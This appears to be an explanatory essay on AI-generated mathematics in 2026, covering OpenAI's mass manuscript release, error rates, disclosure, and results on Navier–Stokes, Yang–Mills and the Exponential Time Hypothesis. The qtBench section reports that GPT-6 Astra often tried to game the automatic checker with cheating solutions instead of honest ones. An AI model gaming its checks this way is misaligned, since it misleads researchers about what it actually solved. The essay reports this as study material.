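Dividing the 372 groups by the 4,000 problems posed gives 9.3%, but not every group is a solved problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems posed. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts only 127 problems with Lean code, or 3.2%. The rate is therefore about 9%, 6% or 3%, depending on whether one counts all progress, claimed full solutions or results that a computer has checked.

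The 4,000 is harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed to solve. A success rate of 6% would be extraordinary if all of them were as hard as Bloom's 68, but much less so if most resembled the neglected conjectures in the encyclopedia of integer sequences. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a success rate of 45% in its earlier announcement, in September. If this was the same model, its success rate can hardly have fallen from 45% to 6% within weeks on similar problems, so the earlier problems were probably easier or OpenAI counted successes differently. A mathematician can't use either rate to predict how the model would do on her problem unless she knows which set of problems hers resembles.

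It is also unclear who came up with the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suggested the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of them, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have favoured questions it had a way to answer, in which case it would do worse on questions from other people.

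As in the invented example, the average of three hours for a result leaves out the roughly 3,600 problems without one. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro corresponds to $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 problems cost that much, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per group of results. If the failures ran longer than the successes, as they usually did on the Erdős problems, OpenAI spent more.

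### Errors found so far

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Hindustan Times counted 127 problems, which is 34% of 372. The percentages probably differ because one figure counts manuscripts and the other counts problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

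The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. None of the three had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that the mistake had spread, and thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first (Infobae, 2026). Because the three withdrawals stem from the same sign error, they do not count as independent failures when estimating an error rate.

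OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified assumptions and updated a citation, so not every revision meant a theorem was false. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. But some of the original errors had invalidated the papers' conclusions, according to a report in The Conversation cited by Infobae.

Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. It isn't clear whether he meant one of the seven or one of the 30, but either share is well below the overall 42%. With so few papers, the gap could be chance, but it may also mean that Lean covers some fields much less well than the overall figure suggests.

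By 29 November the number of reported withdrawals was still three. That is weak evidence that the other 719 manuscripts are sound, because finding a fatal error requires a close reading. If 42% of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, about 420 do not, and many manuscripts are over 100 pages long.

Some of the papers are also very hard to read. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. If he had received it as a journal editor, he said, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. If experts give up on a paper, its errors can go undiscovered and it can stay on the list.

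Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This seems reasonable, but it is one expert's impression. Referees could properly estimate the rate of fatal errors by reading a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs. If they read 50 and found no fatal errors, the rate for the whole group would probably be below 6%. At two referees per paper, that would take 100 reports, about as many as the second round of First Proof needed.

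### What mathematicians asked for and what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI disclosed more in October than it had in August. It published the number of problems posed (4,000), the average computing time, a log of corrections and, for ten results, the prompt and a summary of the model's reasoning. Without the number of problems, nobody outside the company could have calculated even a rough success rate.

The company says it drew on the advice of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Melanie Matchett Wood. After a critical statement by Fields medallists in September, OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, with support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid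 and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. AGMAI can advise companies but has no power over what they do.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the release, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then sets out what they should do if they continue. The table compares its main recommendations on disclosure and checking with what OpenAI did.

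| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Publish a summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | An average over all results |
| Say how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems posed, with no data on which ones failed |
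| Explain how the company chose the problems | Unclear for at least some problems |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | About 42% of main results, with more to follow |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks for alternatives |

AGMAI also asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This would help readers judge contamination. Together, the recommendations cover all four of Tao's omissions. They don't require a comparison with other models, although outsiders could make one if they had access to the model.

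AGMAI later left it to the mathematical community to judge how far OpenAI had followed its advice. OpenAI followed several recommendations at least in part, so *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, is too harsh in claiming that the company ignored the advice completely. But some of the missing details, such as which attempted problems went unsolved and how the company chose its problems, are needed to calculate a meaningful success rate.

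OpenAI disclosed less about one of its next results. On 26 October it announced solutions to three more problems and published the model's output for two of them. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Checking first avoids the problem that Townsend described, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so other mathematicians had heard of a proof they could not examine.

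### When a low success rate is enough

The missing success rate matters to someone deciding whether to try the system on a new problem. It doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so anyone who needs one of the theorems can use it after a reliable check, however many other problems the model failed to solve.

Even a low success rate can be attractive if attempts are cheap. Suppose a research group has 20 open questions, each with an independent 6% chance of being solved. The chance of solving at least one is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, trying all 20 costs $2,000 to $20,000, which is modest if a researcher might otherwise spend months on a single question. Low costs also make more problems worth trying. Few people would spend millions of dollars on a problem less famous than Navier–Stokes, but a few hundred dollars may be worth spending on a lemma for a doctoral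 thesis.

As with any repeated search, this works only if the group can recognise a success easily. If the system writes prose, the group might receive 20 confidently written manuscripts, of which perhaps only one is correct, and reading them could take longer than the system saved. OpenAI somehow separated its 372 groups of results from thousands of failures, and at least three wrong manuscripts still got through. Users would have to do this sorting themselves, unless the system reliably reports when it has failed.

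Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, makes a broader case for the release. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do all sorts of new things. That benefit doesn't depend on the success rate or on whether anyone else can use the model. In October, mathematicians could not try the model on their own problems, and OpenAI gave no date for when it would be available.

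## Choosing questions and explaining answers

A theorem can be harder to think of than to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example from his own research. As soon as he thought of the theorem, he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward, although the full details would have filled hundreds of pages. Writing down the exact statement was easy too. The hard part was sensing that something like it should hold and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

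An AI system that receives a finished statement starts after this work is over. Systems received finished statements in all the tests described above and for most of the announced results, though some of OpenAI's October manuscripts may be exceptions. Models may have added to theory while answering a question, as with Claude's chain of theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee doubts that current models can work out which questions to ask. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), he gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. He believes AI might have sped up this work but would not have come up with the right questions. His claim is hard to test now because current models were almost certainly trained on texts about compressed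 sensing.

Good questions may also become scarcer. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao warns that fruitful open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort that solves a problem before the original project has reached its potential, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Solving a problem usually raises new ones, but only if someone understands the solution well enough to find them.

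### A benchmark for finding rules

Cainelli and colleagues came closer to testing whether AI can pose a conjecture. Their benchmark, qtBench, has 29 open problems and one solved problem about Dyck paths and similar objects. In most of them, the AI has to find a natural rule that explains a family of polynomials, but doesn't have to prove that the rule always works. In this field, a natural rule that fits a lot of data counts as a serious conjecture, and finding one is a contribution even if the proof comes much later.

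The area rule described earlier counts the squares between a Dyck path and the diagonal. A related family of polynomials calls for a second value for each path, and it took specialists eight years to find a rule for it. The rule, which James Haglund published in 2003, is called bounce. Imagine a ball that starts in the bottom left corner. It moves up until it reaches a point where the path steps right, then moves right until it hits the diagonal, and repeats this until it reaches the opposite corner. Each upward step scores the number of times the ball has already returned to the diagonal, and the bounce is the total. These are the values for the five paths on a 3 × 3 grid, with U for up and R for right:

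| Path | Area | Bounce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URURUR | 0 | 3 |
| URUURR | 1 | 2 |
| UURRUR | 1 | 1 |
| UURURR | 2 | 1 |
| UUURRR | 3 | 0 |

Swapping the two columns gives the same five pairs of values. Mathematicians have proved algebraically that this symmetry holds on grids of every size, but they have not found an explicit procedure that turns each path into one with the two values exchanged. Finding one has been an important open problem for decades, and it is one of the 29.

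People chose all of these questions. Cainelli and colleagues collected them from the literature and from conversations with specialists. The "bigger problems" in the paper's subtitle, *From Problems to Solutions and Back to Bigger Problems*, are for mathematicians to solve, and are not harder questions posed by the models. They include whether it is ethical to use AI on a large share of a field's open problems, and who should explain the answers and get the credit.

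GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each problem and produced no solution that passed both the automatic checker and an AI judge. OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposals for 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten genuine and four cheating, and are still assessing the other seven, including a procedure for exchanging area and bounce. They stress that these judgements are informal and do not certify correctness or novelty. OpenAI also used its own setup, and outsiders can't repeat the runs, so we can't tell from the two results how much better the internal models are.

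Three of the ten genuine answers showed that the question rested on a false assumption, and noticing this is part of asking good questions. Each of those problems was to find a rule explaining what a polynomial's coefficients count, on the assumption that the coefficients are never negative. The models found negative coefficients outside the range that the researchers had computed, in one case −528, so no such rule can exist.

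Anyone who invents a definition also has to recognise a good one. To test this, Cainelli and colleagues had Astra write one honest and one cheating solution to each of 51 invented problems. One problem asked for a way to exchange the length of a path's first upward run with the length of its last run to the right. The honest solution reverses the order of the steps and swaps up with right. The cheat lists all paths with runs of, say, 2 and 3 and all those with 3 and 2, then pairs them off in order. This works only because the lists are equally long, which is what the solution should explain.

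Astra then judged the 102 solutions in separate sessions, using a list of known tricks, and classified every one correctly in under 14 seconds. However, the invented problems were fairly simple, and the same model had written the solutions. On the real problems, Astra often decided that a problem was too hard and tried to game the checker instead. Cainelli and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment, meaning that the model knowingly did something they had not asked for. That fits the results, but Astra would have had little reason to cheat if it could find natural rules as easily as it recognises them.

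### The Navier–Stokes manuscript

OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript addressed a question worth asking, but two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they had learned very little from the answer. James Maynard said that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans".

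He complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how the idea connects to other mathematics. A specialist can follow every line of such a proof and still not know which step to try on the next problem. He thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

Tristan Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He was in a dispute with OpenAI over the result, but he also said that the paper he and Alpöge had rushed out was not very well written. The difference, in his view, is that its introduction at least contains all the key ideas.

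The mathematicians did learn that the theorem is very probably true, because the Lean code compiled, but they still lacked the method. Buckmaster expects deeper insight into the equations to provide "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids", and a certificate of correctness does not supply one.

These were early reactions, and specialists can also take months to absorb a difficult human proof. But Hindustan Times reported after a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code makes the proof harder to follow, because a reader who gets stuck on a lemma in the paper may find a different argument in the code.

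### The Jacobian formula and Hadamard matrices

Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's AI-assisted results, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. Mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample of July 2026 and saw from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The enormous progress on Hadamard matrices a month later came with no indication of how it was achieved.

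A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Here is one of size 4:

```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

Above size 2, such tables can exist only if the size is a multiple of 4, and mathematicians have long conjectured that one exists for every multiple of 4. Anyone can check a table by comparing its rows, but the table doesn't show how someone found it.

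The Jacobian formula doesn't show how Claude found it either. But it consists of just three short polynomials. Antena 3's *Problema de matematică din 1939 care a fost rezolvată de inteligența artificială* reports that others had verified the formula by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Within days, people had worked out why the polynomials behave as they do. A large table of signs would be much harder to explain, which may account for part of Williamson's contrast.

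Mathematicians also made the unit distance proof readable. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) recounts that nine outside mathematicians verified the model's construction and wrote it up. Their comments explain where each idea came from and why people had missed it. Their work was easier because the original proof was only 18 pages long and used mostly familiar tools. Doing the same for the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October would take 3,348 expert assignments, at nine per group.

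### The medallists' statement and the replies

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists published a statement titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao (2026), one of the group, counted 25 medallists. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports 24, and Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) reports 27, possibly because more medallists had signed by then. Within a week the statement had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

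The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks in the text that Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints in Romanian. Solving one used to be a clear sign that somebody had new ideas, which others then studied in lectures and discussions. In the English version quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks, so they can solve them without gaining the understanding. This is much like the reward hacking described earlier.

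The medallists also worry about students, who learn to understand a subject and ask their own questions by working on problems. They think other kinds of intellectual work face the same threat. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the statement, told Hindustan Times that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

The idea that understanding is the goal of mathematics is much older than these models. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding."

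Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that goal but predicts in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that the accepted forms of proof and understanding have changed before, for example when mathematicians began to use computers. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He suggests that interpreting AI's proofs may also take "a village of mathematicians", which he does not think is necessarily a flaw. The comparison is limited because each part of the classification had a human author who understood it, while at first no human may understand any part of an AI proof.

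Tim Gowers also declined to sign. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He failed but learned a lot, and did not know that Euler had settled that case over 200 years earlier. So a solved problem can still teach a student who hasn't seen the solution, although a doctoral student usually needs a new result.

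Other mathematicians welcome the tools and share some of the worries. Baker, who has used AI to prove and formalize new theorems, calls it "a fantastic tool" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). He thinks mathematicians should decide what needs protecting before it is permanently lost, and that arguing about whether AI is good or bad misses the point. Buzzard was delighted by the Jacobian counterexample. Maynard, who signed the statement, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes episode could have been a wonderful demonstration of collaboration between humans and AI.

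ot.gr reports that Duminil-Copin cried when OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems he was working on. But he soon recovered, and now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time sharing their knowledge with other scientists, teachers and the public.

The disagreement is partly about whether mathematicians will come to understand the proofs. They quickly did for the Jacobian counterexample and the unit distance problem, but had not for Navier–Stokes by the end of October. Even a good explanation would not fully address the concern about students, because they would still have one fewer open problem to work on.

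OpenAI replied with the advisory group on releases described above, and told NPR that it wanted mathematicians "at the center of shaping the answers". It also said the group would have no say in how fast the company pursued new results. In October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it asked outside experts to explain two of its new results and check that they credit earlier work. OpenAI will claim no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and the experts will get credit for what they write. One of the two results is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain problems have no fast solution. The group explaining it includes the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis. These measures address explanation and credit, but not the medallists' complaint that companies use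 famous problems as benchmarks.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The other result that OpenAI gave to outside experts was its proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists can define an approximate version of the theory on a grid of points. The existence question is roughly whether these approximations lead to a well-defined theory as the grid becomes infinitely fine. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the prose proof to 9 September and its formalization in Lean to 16 October. On 26 October the company gave the manuscript to five physicists, led by David Gross, instead of publishing it. AGMAI called for its immediate release.

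On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members had checked that the code corresponded to the problem, but they wrote that they did "not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. This put them in much the same position as the readers of the Navier–Stokes paper.

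The manuscript appeared about a month after the announcement. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University writes that the committee relented after "a good deal of controversy". The physicists defended the delay by saying they had "neither expected nor solicited" the claim and felt responsible for checking it first. Woit objects that a month of secrecy left others no way to challenge OpenAI's claims. He is a harsh critic who calls the manuscript slop, but he seems right on this point because the company had already announced the result.

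He also disputes what the proof achieves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description of the prize problem does not accept an existence proof based on compactness alone. Compactness guarantees, for example, that any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sublist that approaches some limit. It doesn't identify the limit, and different sublists may approach different limits, as in 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Woit says OpenAI's proof likewise produces a limit without establishing the properties the prize requires.

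Edward Witten, who helped write that description, told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone", though unlikely to change how physicists work. The proof could be a milestone and still not meet the prize's terms. Lean cannot settle whether it meets them, because the dispute is about which statement the prize requires a proof of.

Witten also says that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He considers Balaban's programme very complicated but free of obvious obstacles, and thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. A clear account of the proof would have to distinguish Balaban's contributions from the model's.

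### Whether AI can write the explanation

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that, within hours of the Lean release, other groups used AI agents to write explanatory documents from the code. This shows that models can produce explanations quickly, but it doesn't show whether physicists or mathematicians can learn from them.

Most of the evidence so far on how well AI explains mathematics is discouraging. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University thinks the AI proofs she has examined obscure their ideas, and points out that companies train models to find answers, not to help people understand them (ot.gr). Cainelli and colleagues found that the material from OpenAI's models was poorly written and needed substantial work. In CNA, Manderscheid calls AI's mathematical writing "quite primitive".

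Kra's explanation fits the training methods described earlier. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for instance, gives full marks to a complete and rigorous proof, whether or not a reader can tell which step matters. Models trained this way would probably write unreadable proofs even if they could write clear ones.

On a smaller scale, models do explain mathematics well. When Astra judged the honest solution to the problem about upward and rightward runs, it correctly explained why the program worked. The program turned the path into a branching tree and reflected the tree, which exchanged the leftmost and rightmost branches. The Navier–Stokes paper lacks this kind of insight, but Astra had only a few dozen lines of code to explain.

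Baker finds AI an "amazing writing tool" and uses it to proofread papers and summarise recent developments. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that the mathematician Johannes Schmitt published a paper that labels each paragraph as written by a person or an AI. Claude wrote some passages. In both cases a mathematician could correct the model, which is much harder when nobody yet understands the proof.

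Researchers could test AI explanations by giving some specialists a model's account of a new proof and others an account by human experts, then asking both groups to try to prove a variation of the theorem. If the first group did as well as the second, companies could supply a usable explanation with every proof.

Until then, people have to do most of what Tao calls digestion, which Manderscheid explains as absorbing, simplifying and contextualising a proof. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls this the extraction problem for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. She thinks the proof's millions of lines almost certainly contain new techniques or new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where. Jon Keating of Oxford wonders whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, with hundreds of researchers working together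 to understand a result (ot.gr).

Cainelli and colleagues plan to share their ten solutions, and the proposals still under assessment, with specialists who want to work on them. They suggest that each group of specialists announce which result it is taking on. The group would then write the paper, work out which ideas are new, and present the result at conferences. Cainelli and colleagues also ask others not to build on a solution until someone has digested it, because otherwise poorly understood papers would build on one another.

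This work will attract people only if it helps their careers. Manderscheid writes that mathematicians have long given more prestige to a proof than to an explanation of it, and that AI can now solve many of the problems supervisors used to give doctoral students. He reports that many mathematicians want a doctorate to require digesting a solution and explaining it to others, as well as finding one.

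## Uses of new mathematics outside mathematics

Manderscheid also has a practical reason for wanting people to digest proofs. He argues in CNA that you can't apply a piece of mathematics if you don't know why it works. His example is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Patients used to have to lie still in a loud tube, sometimes for half an hour or more, which was virtually impossible for children without sedation. In the mid-2000s, compressed sensing made it possible to build an image from far fewer measurements, and modern scanners are faster and produce sharper images.

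Compressed sensing came with a method for searching for the simplest image that fits the measurements. Ordinary computers could run this search on real scans, so manufacturers could build it into machines that hospitals could buy. American regulators still did not clear the first commercial scanners that used it until 2017, about ten years after the mathematics was developed.

Many theorems don't lead to anything useful to build. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture includes a construction, but nobody outside mathematics needs to arrange a number of points that has 10²¹ digits. Other theorems provide a method that is too slow for any input people have.

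### When a better algorithm is slower

Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size n of the input, leaving out constant factors. Suppose the standard method takes n³ steps and a new one takes 10⁶ × n^2.37. The new method is faster when

```
10⁶ × n^2.37 < n³
10⁶ < n^0.63
n > 10^(6/0.63), or about 3.3 billion
```

Suppose n is the number of rows in a square table of numbers. A table of that size fills about 90 billion gigabytes, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need almost 1,200 years to process it with either method. At a more realistic n of 10,000, the new method takes 3,000 times as long as the old one.

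The constant in this example is invented, but the exponents come from matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and until recently the best proven exponent was about 2.37. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* summarises a Scientific American report that an OpenAI proof of 24 November 2026 puts the best possible exponent at exactly 9/4. Mathematicians have not fully verified the proof and say the algorithms are impractical. If the constant were still 10⁶, an exponent of 9/4 would lower the crossover to n = 100 million. Keeping the exponent at 2.37 and cutting the constant to 1,000 would lower it to about 58,000. In practice, the constant can matter more than the exponent.

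AIAIAI.FYI also lists a new OpenAI algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as a budget or the hours a machine can run. The algorithm is strongly polynomial, which roughly means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and limits, however large the numbers in the problem are. This would answer an old question in the field. But companies already have software that solves most such problems quickly, and a worst-case guarantee doesn't show that the new algorithm would be faster on ordinary ones.

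### Theorems that practitioners already assumed

Much encryption software needs large prime numbers, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about primes, would change little for that software. To find a large prime, a program picks a random number and tests it with several randomly chosen smaller numbers, called bases. A non-prime passes the test for each base with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes for 40 bases less than once in 10²⁴ cases. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a number n that passes for every base up to 2(ln n)² is certain to be prime. For a 309-digit number, that means testing about a million bases instead of 40. A programmer has little reason to do 25,000 times the work to remove so small a risk.

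NPR reports that engineers and physicists already use the Navier–Stokes equations every day. The breakdown in OpenAI's proof requires a specially designed force and a vortex that becomes thinner without limit. A real fluid consists of molecules, so the equations no longer describe it at such small scales. The proof therefore gives engineers no reason to distrust their calculations for ordinary flows. Buckmaster hopes that a deeper understanding of the equations will eventually lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. That would depend on the ideas in the proof, which mathematicians have yet to extract.

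The existence of Yang–Mills theory is a similar case. According to Hindustan Times, many physicists took the theory's soundness for granted because its predictions already match measurements.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's October result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) contradicts what most computer scientists assumed. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. For example, a rule might require that switch 2 is off or at least one of switches 5 and 9 is on. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule.

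Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. The best practical methods reduce this to roughly 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the factor in front of n cannot shrink indefinitely:

There is a fixed δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

OpenAI claims to have an algorithm that solves the puzzle and counts all its solutions in about 2^(C·n·ln ln n/√ln n) steps, for some constant C. As n grows, the factor multiplying n in the exponent eventually falls below any positive δ, but extremely slowly, since squaring n makes √ln n only about 1.4 times as large. The algorithm doesn't settle the P versus NP problem, which would require an algorithm whose number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, or a proof that none exists.

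Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. Take three switches and the rules "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the solutions for each rule separately and multiply, but they share switch 2. The method gets around this as follows:

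1. Give each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores and adding up over all settings gives the number of solutions, 5.
2. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. For other values of T, the total works out to 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. The first rule has three solutions and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
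4. The total changes with a slope of −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises it from 3 to 5, the number of solutions.

In a large puzzle, the algorithm does this for many rules at once. The line becomes a curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from a few values of T where the puzzle nearly splits into small groups.

#### How well people have checked it

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and the company verified it in Lean the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but it still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*). Hours after OpenAI's announcement on 26 October, Anthropic said that its model had reached a nearly identical result, also on 16 October, and that Lean had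 accepted it too (GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*).

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead a review, but wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification. At the end of October, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that nobody had independently verified the proofs. Since then, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), by a group at MIT, has treated the hypothesis as false. The separate formal proofs from two companies are strong evidence that the result is right, but people still have to read the Lean statements, particularly the definition of an algorithm's running time.

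#### Why nobody can use the algorithm

OpenAI's paper gives no value for the constant C. Dias and Lima calculate that the algorithm's bound beats trying every setting only above 10³² switches if C is 2, and above 10¹²⁶ if C is 3. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also extract the actual constants from the method that gives OpenAI's best bound. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees a saving only when the total number of switches and rules is more than a billion digits long in binary.

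In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best known methods. With one rule per switch, it becomes faster than they are at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules, and his improvements lower this crossover point to 2⁴²⁰. For puzzles with any number of rules, his improved estimate of the crossover point is still 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. He also argues that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can help with such puzzles below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. He wrote the preprint with Claude, but he cites a separate calculation that also gives 2³³⁸⁵⁸ for the original algorithm.

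GeekWeek puts the crossover at 10 million switches. Even with few rules per switch, that would require a constant C of about 4, but Dias and Lima extracted a C of about 600,000 for typical hard puzzles. Their figure is more credible because they show how they derived it.

#### What happens to the work built on it

Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems have no fast exact algorithm. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers depend on it, and Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look.

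The damage seems to be much smaller than that suggests. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve puzzles of this kind with descriptions of length L in about 2^(L^0.99) steps, and the same holds for any other fixed exponent below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they divide n by something that grows more slowly than any power of n.

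Most of the old results still hold in a slightly weaker form. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Some finer distinctions are lost, such as whether a problem needs an exponent of k or k log k. But a software engineer who gave up looking for a fast exact algorithm because of ETH has no practical reason to start again.

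### Programs that Google already runs

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had written a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When jobs fill a machine's memory, any free processors sit idle, so the rule is meant to match each job to the memory and processors a machine has left. Google had been using the rule for more than a year and said it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000.

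AlphaEvolve also made one of the matrix multiplication routines used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster by finding a better way to cut large matrices into blocks that suit the chip. This reduced total training time by 1%, which suggests that the routine accounts for about a twentieth of the training time. The same announcement included a mathematical result that attracted more attention, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. That was the first improvement on a method from 1969, but it did not contribute to the faster training.

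All of these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them without access to its data centres. The company presumably chose its best examples, but it had good reason to measure the savings carefully, since a bad scheduling rule would cost it money.

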